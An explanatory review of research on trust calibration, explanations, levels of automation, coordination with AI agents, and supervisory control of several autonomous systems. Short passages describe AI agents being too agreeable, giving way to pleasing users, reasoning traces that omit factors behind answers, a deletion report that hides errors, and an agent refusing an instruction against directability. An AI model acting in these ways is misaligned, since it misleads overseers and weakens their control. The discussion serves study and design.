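A rise in trust is not necessarily a success. The agent in Mercado and colleagues' experiment was equally accurate at every level of transparency, so the higher trust ratings show only that people liked it more. The evidence for better calibration is that people accepted and rejected its advice more appropriately, but this measures reliance rather than trust. Chen and colleagues did not expect trust to increase with transparency in general. If a display reveals that a machine is unreliable, people should trust it less.

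*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) examined how the amount of information affects complacency. Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while software suggested route changes. The software gave no reason, a short reason such as "Dense fog ahead", or the reason and the age of the information, such as "1 hour".

The 2018 review reports that when participants knew little else about the new route, a short reason made them less complacent and improved their choices. Adding the age of the information undid the benefit, perhaps because the age was hard to interpret when fog can clear or thicken in an hour. People trusted the software more in the two conditions where they performed worse, so a designer who measured only trust would have chosen the wrong display.

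In a second experiment, participants could see information about both routes. The reasons now helped much less, and they seemed to harm the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency. An explanation is probably most useful when it gives the operator information they can't easily get otherwise.

Good calibration also does not guarantee good joint performance. Someone who knows exactly how often a machine fails may realize that she needs help when it does, but still be unable to do the task.

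### Showing how certain the machine is

Showing a machine's certainty has had mixed results, although it seems like the most useful thing to show because it could direct an operator's attention to the cases that need checking. In the experiment with 131 students, 67 also saw whether the recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each piece of advice. This had no overall effect on how accurately they used the advice. When confidence was lower, they rejected more of both the wrong advice and the right advice.

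McGuirl and Sarter (2006) found a clearer benefit for pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the system's confidence change from case to case were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But many who saw the confidence levels rejected all low-confidence advice. If such advice is right 60% of the time and there are only two options, a pilot who always rejects it will do worse than one who always accepts it. A confidence display therefore needs to show what "low" means, and the machine's confidence has to predict its errors well.

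The 2018 review also describes a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. People understood the robot better when the display showed the robot's predictions as well as its reasons. Also showing its uncertainty brought no further benefit.

### Telling people where the machine fails

Operators form a mental model of a machine even if nobody explains it to them, so designers can try to include its weaknesses in that model from the start. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that took this approach. Some participants learned about a specific weakness of the AI system supporting them, and others did not. Those who knew about the weakness performed better, particularly when the AI made an error. After using the system, they trusted it about as much as the others did.

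People may have performed better without a change in trust because they learned when to doubt the AI rather than to doubt it in general. In Lee and See's terms, their trust may have become more specific, which a general rating would not measure.

Knowing that a machine is poor can also keep people alert. Harvard D3 describes a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters knew the quality of the AI they were using. Those with a "bad" AI spent more time on each application, checked the AI's claims, and did better than recruiters with a "good" one. The result shows that a machine's accuracy alone is not enough to predict how well a person and the machine will do together, though Dell'Acqua does not recommend buying worse AI.

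A study of people without medical training is less encouraging. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI system's assessments of moles and other skin marks. Each participant saw 15 cases. The display showed a score for the likelihood of melanoma and a reliability score, which was low if the image was unlike those the model had learned from. It also showed a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the prediction.

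Before they started, participants received one of five introductions. One contained no examples. Three showed confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or one of each. The fifth showed one of each, with a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a lot, even though the skin was the same.

People who received the warning about a limitation rated their trust in individual predictions at about 73 out of 100, compared with 67 for people who saw no examples. People may take openness about a flaw as a sign of quality, or they may feel more comfortable with a system they have heard more about. Ventura and colleagues assessed calibration by comparing trust in individual predictions with six measures of the AI's performance. The two groups' calibration differed on three of these measures.

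Even this is weak evidence for the warning itself. The fairest comparison is with people who saw the same two kinds of example without the warning, and their trust did not differ significantly. Which 15 cases people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well their trust in the predictions was calibrated, while the introduction accounted for about 3%.

Calibration did not improve with experience either, but participants never found out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. They also did not have to make a diagnosis or decide whether to see a doctor, so the study did not measure joint performance.

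The warnings in the two studies also differ in how useful they could be. Someone who knows that a system fails in a recognisable situation can take over when that situation arises, but knowing only that small changes to a photograph can affect the result doesn't help them tell which photograph has misled the system. For the same reason, "misses people under trees" is a better warning than "may make mistakes".

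### When an explanation ends the search

Explanations of single decisions can help a great deal. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) gave experts either plain AI predictions or predictions with heatmaps. Factory workers assessed electronic products for defects 9,600 times, and radiologists assessed chest X-rays 5,650 times. Both groups did better with heatmaps, and the factory workers' median error rate was a fifth as high as with plain predictions.

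A heatmap marks a place on the product, and an experienced worker can look there and see whether anything is wrong. It may have helped so much because it made the prediction quicker to check.

Reasons can also be more useful than descriptions. Koo and colleagues had a partly automated car tell drivers what it was doing, why, or both. Drivers who heard only what it was doing drove poorly, while those who heard only the reason drove better and preferred it. Those who heard both drove most safely but felt worse about it. Schraagen and colleagues (2020) compared several types of explanation from a self-driving car and measured trust, satisfaction and mental models separately. This is sensible because a passenger can be satisfied with an explanation and still be unable to predict what the car will do next.

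Many explanations are harder to check than a heatmap. People can stop searching once the data fit their frame well, so a fluent explanation can lead them to stop asking questions before they have looked at the data. Once everything seems to make sense, a contrary detail has to be quite striking to make them reconsider. Language models can produce a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, so fluency is little help in telling them apart.

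The wording of a machine's advice can affect how much it appeals to people without making it more accurate. Lee and See cite research in which software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant people, while software that used phrases such as "Perhaps you should do this" appealed to submissive people.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues studied 200 people and found that explanations helped them evaluate advice critically. But explanations could also raise people's trust in the system's competence, which gives them less reason to evaluate the advice.

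A wrong explanation can do harm even when the advice is right. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) reports an experiment in which 160 people made decisions with the help of AI. Incorrect explanations with correct advice made the people and the AI perform worse together. People also learned faulty ways of reasoning from these explanations and still used them after the AI was gone. A supervisor who checked only whether the AI's answers were right would have missed these effects.

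One remedy is to have people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. Ventura and colleagues cite work by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), who found that such "cognitive forcing" reduces overreliance and can improve joint performance, even when the machine also gives an explanation. People then have their own frame to compare with the explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chose its interface by user ratings might remove the feature that reduces overreliance. The extra step also takes time, as critiquing does in flight planning.

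### Active exploration for trusting

With all these displays, the designer decides in advance what the operator will need to know. Robert Hoffman, Matthew Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2013 that operators also be able to investigate the machine themselves, an approach they called "active exploration for trusting". The operator probes the machine and looks for evidence against her current opinion of it. Afterwards she can trace why her trust rose or fell.

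Suppose the river forecaster's software predicts a peak of 3.6 metres at the bridge, and she hears that the dam upstream may release water. She does not know whether the software takes the dam into account. Judging by past records, a release of this size would raise the river by about 0.4 metres. To test the software without affecting any real warning, she copies tonight's prediction and adds the release to the copy's data. Before running it, she writes down that the peak should rise to about 4.0 metres.

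| Result | What it suggests | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| The peak rises to about 4.0 metres | The software handles a release of this size reasonably well | Rely on the prediction once the actual release is in the data |
| The peak stays at 3.6 metres | The software ignores the dam | Stop relying on the predicted peak during a release, but keep using it for rain alone |
| The peak rises to 5.6 metres | The software includes the dam but exaggerates its effect | Use the original prediction and add 0.4 metres by hand |
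| The peak falls | There may be a fault that affects more than the dam | Stop relying on any of its predictions until somebody finds the fault |

The operator should write down the expected result before the probe, because it is easy to find a reason afterwards why any result was fine. A probe can correct unjustified trust only if some result would make the operator trust the machine less. To correct unjustified mistrust, a jaded forecaster should likewise decide beforehand what result would make her trust it more.

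She could instead ask the software whether it includes the dam, but the probe is better evidence, as some invented probabilities show. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the software includes the dam. If it does, the predicted peak will rise in 95% of probes, and if it does not, the peak will still rise in 10%, for example because of a mistake in setting up the test. A rise then increases her estimate to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. No rise reduces it to about 5%.

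Now suppose the software's written explanation would mention the dam 95% of the time if the prediction included it, and 80% of the time if not, because dams are an obvious thing to mention. Reading about the dam increases her estimate only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. The explanation might be much more pleasant to read than a table of river levels, but it would look nearly the same whether or not the prediction included the dam.

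This probe covers only one release on one night, and a much larger release might take the software outside its competence envelope. Probing also takes time, so forecasters would do better to run most of their probes on quiet nights and keep the results. As with the stuck gauge, what she learns helps only if she can act on it.

The tracing could be as simple as a log. At 2:10, the forecaster records that she stopped relying on the predicted peak, that a simulated release had no effect, and that she still trusts the software for rain. If a developer adds the dam to the software the following month, her colleagues can see that her reason for mistrusting it is gone and simulate the release again. She should make the entry at the time, because by morning she will know how high the river rose, which may change how she remembers her reasons.

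Researchers have built and tested parts of this idea, with mixed results. *To Err Is AI! Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems* (2024) had people look for an AI system's faults in a study with 234 participants. They relied on the AI less afterwards, but not more appropriately. Looking for faults may make people overestimate how common they are, a risk with any method that emphasises disconfirming evidence. In the forecaster's case, a good result on the dam should count as much as a bad one.

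Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, had more success with a structured review. To help people assess an AI agent, they adapted the after-action review, in which soldiers go over what they expected, what happened and why. People who followed this procedure found more of the agent's faults than people who did not. An operator who finds a fault still has to decide how much it should change her reliance on the agent.

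A test of the whole approach would give some operators a way to probe the machine and keep a log, then measure their trust, reliance and the results of their work separately. It should include machines that people trust too little as well as machines they trust too much. Otherwise, a method that only made everyone suspicious could look like a success. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State News, 2025) reports a similar recommendation from researchers that organisations evaluate people and AI together, with the AI performing well, moderately and badly.

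## How people and machines divide and coordinate work

An operator who knows that a search drone misses people under trees can send someone to search there on foot. Her knowledge is useful because she is free to divide the search differently. Designers often fix such divisions in advance by deciding how much of a job to give the machine, and many call the result a level of automation.

### Levels of automation

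Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale of automation in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1, the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4, the computer offers options, narrows them down or suggests one. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects in time. From level 7 up, it acts by itself and the person learns less and less about what it did, until at level 10 it ignores the person. The flight-planning tool that displayed a suggested route was at level 4.

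*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four types of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each type has its own level, because a single number poorly describes a machine that does several things. For example, weather radar software that filters echoes without human approval, but leaves the forecast to the forecaster, has a high level of automation for acquiring information and a low level for choosing an action. The designer picks a level for each type, then considers how it would affect people's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. The designer next considers the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

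Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, object that assigning functions one by one hides how much they depend on each other. Suppose river software watches the gauges and a forecaster issues the warnings. An allocation table would list these as separate jobs. It wouldn't show that the forecaster can't time a warning well without knowing which gauges the software has left out, or that the software can't predict the peak without accounting for a dam release she heard about by telephone.

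Defenders of levels can reply that they anticipated part of this criticism. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation changes what people do and can create new demands for coordination, which is why their model's main criteria for evaluating a design are its effects on people. Levels also let researchers compare machines, and Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues could hardly have combined their 18 experiments without such a ranking.

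The model is a good answer to the criticism that levels of automation ignore the operator, but it doesn't help a designer work out what information the forecaster and the software must exchange. A designer could conclude from it that level 6 is too high for issuing flood warnings and still not provide a way to enter the dam release.

### The advice to drop levels

A Defense Science Board task force found that the US armed services, and even groups within one service, were spending time and money on rival definitions of autonomy (*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, 2012). In a briefing, the board recommended that the military "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy".

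The task force thought that levels drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. It also thought they gave the impression that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission, when several functions run at once and the division of work in each can change from minute to minute. According to the task force, people had misread Sheridan, who meant the levels as a vocabulary for describing who is doing what at a given moment. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

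The task force instead proposed that designers consider who in the chain of command uses the automation, how its role changes during a mission, and what each improvement makes worse elsewhere. One such trade-off is between performing optimally in expected conditions and adapting to unexpected ones. For example, as demand for unmanned aircraft outgrew what the system could handle, it became common for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol, which a level of autonomy assigned to the aircraft would not show.

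The task force argued from its review of military programmes and did not test whether projects that abandon levels turn out better. It also kept more of the old approach than its advice suggests, since designers using its framework still allocate cognitive functions between people and computers. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) still cites the ten-level scale as the standard example, but adds that authority can differ between gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. It seems reasonable to use levels to summarise a design, but designers need something else to produce one.

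### What joint activity requires

One possible model for how people and machines coordinate comes from research on how people coordinate with each other. In a joint activity, what one party does depends on what another does over a series of actions. The linguistic theorist Herbert Clark compared joint activity to playing a duet, which demands more of a pianist than playing the same notes alone.

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) name four requirements for joint activity. The parties have to be able to predict each other's actions, redirect each other when conditions change, and maintain common ground. They also need a "basic compact", a usually unspoken agreement to work together, put some shared goals ahead of their own short-term ones, repair misunderstandings, and give notice before dropping out. A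 driver rushing somebody to hospital may likewise turn on the hazard lights to warn others that the car will no longer behave as they expect.

Maintaining common ground takes continuing effort. In an army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether a member of his staff had noticed it, so he called to make sure. The display showed the event to both men, but did not show either of them whether the other had noticed it.

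The researchers turned these requirements into ten challenges for designers. In the table's invented examples, an AI agent helps the emergency manager evacuate her flooded valley.

| Challenge | What the agent would do |
|---|---|
| Basic compact | Report at once that it can no longer book buses |
| Adequate models of others | Recognise that the manager is waiting for news of the bridge |
| Predictability | Book buses in a way she can plan around |
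| Directability | Stop sending buses north when she tells it to |
| Revealing status and intentions | Show which villages it has called and which come next |
| Interpreting signals | Keep its messages short when hers become hurried |
| Goal negotiation | Point out that the deadline conflicts with the needs of the nursing home |
| Collaborative planning | Treat the plan as a draft that either of them can change |
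| Managing attention | Interrupt her about the bridge, but not about every bus |
| Controlling costs | Make routine calls without asking her to approve each one |

An agent that adapts to a manager's style may become harder for the manager to predict, as Klein and colleagues noticed. Alarms are an imperfect way to manage attention because a fixed threshold tends to set them off too early or too late. For example, autopilots have, without alerting the crew, compensated for ice on a wing until they neared the limit of what they could correct, then handed over an aircraft that was already difficult to control.

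### What AI agents can do now

In 2004, Klein and colleagues judged that no automation "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into the kind of compact that people make. Few agents of the time could interpret their operators' signals at all. Agents built on language models can now discuss a job in ordinary language, carry it out with software tools and report problems. They have more trouble keeping track of what they and their partners know, intend and have agreed to.

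An agent can accept a goal and work towards it through many steps, but according to Mirsky and colleagues, people usually specify the result they want much more clearly than who has authority over each step. Protocols that connect agents to each other and to their tools don't determine who has that authority, which commitments the parties share, or how the plan should change if one of them can't deliver. Mirsky and colleagues propose that the software keep a record of responsibilities and unfinished commitments, so that when something fails, the parties coordinate again and the model doesn't just retry.

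**Common ground.** *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites 2025 research that found AI models lacked the patterns of interaction needed to build common ground, and that collaboration improved when researchers adapted the models to use more of these patterns. This suggests that the gap comes at least partly from training. The benchmark's first results cover only GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, so they are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026) adds that in many current collaborations, agents respond to instructions without actively inferring their partners' intentions as the work goes on. That may partly reflect how people choose to use them.

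**Models of the partner.** Language models have done well on tests of "theory of mind", the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others, but their scores still depend on how the tester words the task. Mirsky and colleagues warn that an agent can give a plausible account of someone's intentions without keeping to it or revising it properly. For example, an agent might correctly explain why the manager is avoiding the bridge, then send a bus across it an hour later.

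**Predictability.** People can compensate for some of this by learning what to expect. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) describes language models' output as unpredictable and argues that coordination benefits when users form and revise a mental model of what the AI knows and can do. This can help even if the AI does not share the user's intentions. However, the person still does most of the predicting, whereas Klein and colleagues wanted people and machines to predict each other.

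**Directability** has changed a lot since 2004, because a user can now redirect an agent with a sentence. Getting the agent to stop and ask at the right moments is harder. Mirsky and colleagues imagine a personal assistant that may move a routine appointment on its own but should not cancel an important meeting. It has to ask often enough to avoid overstepping, but not so often that it is of little use. Asking also doesn't help if the user lacks the time or knowledge to answer. Mirsky and colleagues suggest letting users limit an agent's tools, resources and scope in advance, which resembles the adjustable "policies" that Klein and colleagues described.

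**Status and intentions.** Agents readily explain what they are doing, but the explanation can be incomplete. Mirsky and colleagues cite evidence that the reasoning a model writes before its answer can omit factors that influenced the answer. A manager who reads this reasoning may mistake a partial account of the agent's intentions for a full one.

**Negotiation.** *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) tested agents on joint decisions in which no party could observe everything. The agents were not reliable. They exchanged and combined too little information and made errors in reasoning and mathematics, though discussion sometimes gave them a chance to correct mistakes. Agents can also be too agreeable. If a manager insists on a six o'clock deadline and the agent gives way, nobody has weighed the deadline against the safety of a nursing home's residents.

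### Interdependence analysis

A requirement such as "be predictable" is hard to turn into particular features of a machine, and Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues developed a method for doing so. They ask where the parties depend on each other, and call a dependence "hard" if the job can't go ahead without help and "soft" if help would merely make the work faster or more reliable. For example, relying on a colleague to warn you to watch your step is a soft dependence. They observed that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle soft dependence.

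The designer first breaks the job into small steps and writes down the knowledge, skills and resources that each requires. For every step, she then considers each party in turn as the one who performs it, using four grades:

- The performer can do the step alone.
- It can do the step, but not reliably, like a robot that sometimes fails to recognise a coffee mug.
- It can do part of the step, like a robot that can lift 50 pounds when the load is heavier.
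- It can't do the step at all, like a robot with no means of opening a door.

She also grades what the other party could contribute: nothing, greater efficiency, greater reliability, or help the performer can't do without. Finally, for each kind of help she wants to support, she works out what must be observable, predictable and directable. Observability means that each party shows its own state and can read the other's. Predictability means that each party acts so that the other can plan around its actions, and takes the other's actions into account. Directability means that each party can influence the other.

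Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can steer around obstacles but sometimes misjudges whether it could drive over one. For a person to help, she has to see the obstacle, the robot has to ask her before it proceeds, and her answer has to change what it does. The original designer met all three requirements with a picture on a handheld screen and a yes-or-no question.

The team used the method in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which 26 teams operated a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose and attach it to a tap. The team first recorded a successful grasp as a script and had the robot replay it. This failed repeatedly, because the robot could not verify its grasp and the script gave the operator no chance to do so. The team then let the operator step through the script, which helped her see problems but not fix them.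 In the final version, she could also change, repeat or skip a step.

Over five runs of the hose task, the team used about 50 scripts and let half of them run without intervention. Eight scripts failed, and the team recovered every time. Operators gave 99% of arm commands by moving a virtual arm on the screen. The other 1% controlled individual joints, and three of the five runs needed them. Those three runs would have failed if a designer had removed the joint controls to simplify the screen.

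The team won with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. The win shows that the method can produce a good system, but the winners had invented the method, and they differed from other teams in many other ways, including how much effort they put into reliable walking. The comparison between versions of the script is more convincing because the robot and the task stayed the same.

### An agent that edits a database

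The same analysis applies to software. In an invented example, the emergency manager's district keeps a database of 40,000 residents who receive flood warnings by telephone, and an officer asks an AI agent to remove duplicate records.

| Step | The agent alone | What the officer can add | Observable | Predictable | Directable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find duplicates | Can do it, with some errors | Reliability: she knows which relatives share a phone | The details that match in each pair | Which pairs it will refer to her | She can reject a pair or change the matching rule |
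| Choose which record to keep | Can do part of it, without the care team's notes | Essential: she knows who needs a wheelchair bus | Every difference between the records | It waits if the records conflict | She can choose the record |
| Delete the rest | Can do it | Nothing during the two seconds it takes | The full list before deletion | It will delete only what is listed | She can cancel beforehand |
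| Check the result | Can count records, but can't tell whether a resident is missing | Essential: she can phone some of the households | Which records it deleted, and why | The check comes before the next warning | She can restore any record |

Suppose the agent deletes 1,200 records and is right about 99% of them. Twelve residents will get no warning of the next flood. If the agent reports only that it removed 1,200 duplicates, the officer can't tell from the report that any deletions were wrong, or which ones. She can accept the total without checking it, check the records by hand, or stop using the agent.

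Her mistrust would be reasonable, since she can't see whether the agent made mistakes, but whether it is justified depends on what the agent did. Even if the agent had made no errors, she would have the same reason to doubt it, and she would find nothing in its report to show that her doubt was mistaken. The gap in the table therefore makes it hard for her to tell whether she trusts the agent too much or too little.

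Each kind of gap needs its own fix. If the officer can see a wrongly deleted record but can't restore it, she needs a way to undo the deletion, and a better explanation won't help. If the agent refers doubtful pairs to her inconsistently, she has to check every pair. A consistent rule could save her most of that work. For example, if the agent always referred its 60 most doubtful pairs, and these included ten of the twelve errors, she could prevent ten errors by checking 5% of the pairs.

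The table's usefulness depends on the accuracy of the judgements in it. A designer who wrongly grades the agent as fully reliable at matching names will see no reason to show the pairs. Grades can also go out of date when the developer updates the model. And because almost any step could benefit from some help, a designer who supported every soft dependence would give the officer too many lists and questions. Johnson and colleagues say that the aim is sufficient rather than maximum observability, predictability and directability, but their method does not directly address the time and effort that coordination takes.

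### From calibration to responsiveness

The officer and the agent may work together for months, and each exchange can change the next. Erin Chiou and John Lee focus on such sequences of exchanges in *Trusting Automation*. They argue that more capable automation and flatter organisations are turning operators into "co-operators", and that a machine's ability to resolve conflicting goals may come to matter more than its reliability.

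Calibration usually means checking whether a person's trust matches the machine's ability, which is taken as given. But if the officer rejects three pairs of relatives who share a phone, and the agent then refers all such pairs to her, her rejections have made the agent more trustworthy. Chiou and John Lee propose that researchers study the parties' situation, how they interpret each other's signals, the order of their exchanges, and the strategies they develop.

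In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica Lee try to make responsivity measurable, which they define as the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations, within particular goals. Under their five working criteria, a responsive machine has the resources for its task and communicates when it lacks them, anticipates the person's needs, makes the division of work clear, understands its context, and puts shared goals first.

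A designer testing the database agent would measure more than its accuracy on clean records. The test would include records the agent can't interpret, to see whether it reports the difficulty at the time, because a warning in the terms of use would not be enough. A fast answer could count against the agent if it interrupted the officer during a flood call. The test would also have to include different officers and last long enough to show whether the agent adapts to their corrections.

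The criteria are at an early stage. A group of experts listed 15 common problems, sorted them into five groups and began checking them against published research, starting with the 315 most relevant of 2,981 titles. They found substantial support for the problems, though more for popular topics such as feedback. They had not yet tested a finished scale on people.

Under the criterion about shared goals, Chiou and Jessica Lee want a machine to favour the commander's goals over its user's wishes when the two conflict. If a tired officer tells the agent to skip the final check, refusing may serve the district better, but it also makes the agent less directable. Somebody has to decide beforehand which instructions the officer can override. Responsiveness could also mislead her if the agent learned to please her instead of finding duplicates.

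### The dispute over "teammates"

Many researchers use the word "teammates" for machines that work this closely with people. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) write in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* that as AI advances, machines must act as teammates and not merely as tools. The best argument for the word is that it reminds designers of requirements they would otherwise neglect. For example, an agent that books buses should warn people before it stops working, which nobody expects of a simple tool like a hammer.

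Calling a machine a teammate also affects how people behave. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023) describes an experiment by Walliser and colleagues in which people worked with a human or an autonomous partner and either collaborated with it as a teammate or directed it as a tool. People in the teammate condition sent more messages about the task, equally often to human and autonomous partners, though more messages do not necessarily mean better work. They sent acknowledgements and messages about performance only to humans. People use acknowledgements to maintain common ground, so calling the machine a teammate did not produce everything that teamwork involves.

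The same review argues against using the word "team" loosely. Engineers often apply it to any collection of people and robots, even without the interdependence or common identity that define a team. Words borrowed from human relationships lead people to expect abilities the machine lacks. A human colleague who promises to restore a deleted record has a reputation to protect and may feel bad about a resident who missed a warning. The review argues that machines have nothing to lose, so only the human partner is vulnerable. An officer who hears "teammate" may take an agent's polite tone as a sign of commitment.

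In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought agents might eventually be team members in the way a young child or a novice can be, literal-minded and with little sense of nuance. The comparison fits today's agents badly, since they can be fluent and expert at one step and lose track of an agreement at the next. People usually take fluency as a sign of understanding, so this unevenness makes false expectations more likely.

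A machine can be held to the requirements of teamwork without being called a team member. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) provides separate scales for how well people think an AI partner cooperates and whether they see it as a team member. An officer could rate the database agent high on cooperation and low on team membership, and the work might still go well.

Accountability is the strongest reason for care. Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, argue that people and machines produce responsible action jointly. This convincingly describes how twelve residents came to miss a warning, since the agent matched the names, a designer left out the list, and the officer accepted the total. But those residents need somebody who can explain what happened, restore their records and answer for the decision to use the agent,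 and attributing the error to the team doesn't identify anyone. The district could add a column to the table naming the person who answers for each step, provided that person has the information and authority to change the outcome.

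## How people supervise several autonomous systems

A person responsible for one agent's work is often responsible for several others. Their job is supervisory control, which means setting goals for automation, monitoring it and intervening when needed. Thomas Sheridan, who helped devise the ten-level scale of automation, divided the supervisor's work into five stages: planning, teaching (instructing the automation), monitoring, intervening and learning. In the table, an operator supervises six drones searching a flooded valley for people.

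| Stage | What the operator does | What she has to work out | Where trust comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Divides the valley between the drones and a crew on foot | Where people are likely to be | She sends the crew to the woods because the drones miss people under trees |
| Instruct | Sets each drone's area, height and battery limit | How a drone will carry out the instruction | She sets tighter limits for a drone she trusts less |
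| Monitor | Looks at each drone in turn | Whether an odd picture means something on the ground or a fault in the camera | She decides how long to leave each drone alone |
| Intervene | Takes over a drone or sends it elsewhere | What went wrong, and how much of the plan still works | She decides whether to hand control back |
| Learn | Compares the drones' finds with the crew's | Whether she was right about what the drones can do | She divides the next search differently |

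Sensemaking matters most while the operator monitors the drones and intervenes. Replanning usually begins when she intervenes, since a drone that goes back to recharge leaves an area that nobody is searching. Trust affects all five stages of supervision, but its effect on monitoring largely determines how many drones she can supervise.

### The fan-out estimate

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who studied how people control robots, proposed a simple estimate of how many agents one person can handle, known as fan-out:

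agents per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long an agent can safely work without attention, and interaction time is how long a person must attend to it before leaving it alone again. Suppose a drone can search for 20 minutes on its own and then needs 4 minutes of the operator's time. While it works alone, she can attend to five other drones for 4 minutes each, so she can handle six in all.

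| Case | Neglect time | Interaction time | Agents per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 minutes | 4 minutes | 6 |
| She needs 2 minutes to regain the picture at each switch | 20 minutes | 6 minutes | 4.3 |
| Mistrust halves the neglect time | 10 minutes | 4 minutes | 3.5 |
| Both | 10 minutes | 6 minutes | 2.7 |
| She gives each drone only a glance | 20 minutes | 1 minute | 21 |

The operator spends the 2 minutes in the second row on sensemaking, which means remembering what this drone was doing, seeing what has changed and deciding whether it needs anything. In 2008, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell reported a simulation of one person controlling several unmanned aircraft. The predicted number of aircraft that one person could control fell by up to 67% when they included the time that aircraft spent waiting. Most of that waiting happened because the operator had lost track of the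 situation.

The operator's mistrust in the third row is unjustified if the drones really are safe alone for 20 minutes, and she supervises two or three fewer than she could. If they are safe for only 10, her mistrust is justified and the original estimate was too high. An operator who overtrusts the drones and leaves each one alone for 40 minutes could run 11 of them by the formula, but each would be past the safe limit for half of that time.

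The last row shows how easily fan-out can mislead. Operators can raise it most quickly by doing less at each visit to a system, and the formula does not account for whether they noticed anything while there.

It also treats the agents as identical and assumes that they need attention at regular intervals. In practice, some will need attention at the same time, and an operator with six drones has no spare time to catch up, because six 4-minute visits fill the whole 24-minute cycle. She would need to supervise fewer than six to have time for even a brief additional task, such as a telephone call.

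### Failures with a common cause

The most serious omission is the possibility that several agents fail at once for the same reason. Suppose each of the six drones has a 1% chance of needing urgent help in any hour. If their failures are independent, two or more will need help in the same hour about once in 700 hours. Suppose all six also depend on one radio relay, which fails once in 200 hours. Relay failures will then cause simultaneous emergencies more than three times as often as coincidence does, and each one will involve all six drones.

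If an operator helps drones one at a time and spends 4 minutes on each, the sixth drone waits 20 minutes. If the operator also needs 2 minutes to regain awareness of the situation each time, it waits 30. Planning for this case requires estimating how many drones the operator can rescue before the last one runs into trouble, which could be two or three.

When a broken relay sets off alarms on six drones, their operator can respond much better if she recognises that they share one fault. She could then bring all the drones home with a single command, provided the designer included one that does not depend on the relay. A display that lists six separate alarms makes the common cause harder to see. She should also trust all six drones less if the map they share contains an error, but a dirty camera on one drone is no reason to doubt the other five.

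AI agents often share an underlying model, instructions or a database. Adding a second agent to check the first may therefore help less than adding a second instrument of a different kind.

### NASA's ground-station simulation

Airlines and NASA have considered having one person on the ground help the crews of many aircraft. In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues describe a simulation of this job at NASA's Ames Research Center. After about three and a half hours of training, four dispatchers and two airline pilots each worked through two 50-minute scenarios. Each scenario called for about six diversions, in which bad weather, mechanical trouble or a sick passenger forced an aircraft to land somewhere else.

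The paper lists up to 30 aircraft at the start of a scenario, while slides on the same study by Brandt, Russell and colleagues list about 40 per scenario. Both could be right if more aircraft joined later.

In both scenarios, a planning tool ranked the airports where a troubled aircraft could land. In one of them, the operator had extra features designed to make the tool a better partner:

- She could call up one of 13 "plays", such as a medical emergency, and get a checklist that divided the tasks between her and the automation.
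- She could see the factors behind each recommendation and how much weight each carried. In one medical emergency, for example, the tool put Cheyenne above Denver, which was closer, because Cheyenne had a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport.
- She could change the weights and run the search again.

All six participants preferred the station with these features. They were also more confident that their own diversions were appropriate, rating their confidence 7.8 on a scale of 1 to 9 with the features and 6.3 without them (p = .01). Their ratings of whether they would rely on the tool's recommendation without hesitation were 5.7 with the features and 5.2 without them, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .41). One participant thought the tool still "needs some TLC to be trusted".

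Six people are enough to find out whether a design is usable and what is wrong with it. If a problem bothers half of all operators, six participants will almost certainly include someone who runs into it. The slides list several problems, including too many spoken announcements, voice commands that worked badly, and plays whose purpose participants did not always understand.

The study had too few participants to show that the features made no difference to reliance, and it could have missed quite a large effect. The rise in confidence is more convincing, and would only just remain statistically significant after a standard correction for the paper's five comparisons. But people can become more confident without choosing better airports, and the paper can't show whether their choices improved because it covers only ratings. The researchers published the behavioural data separately.

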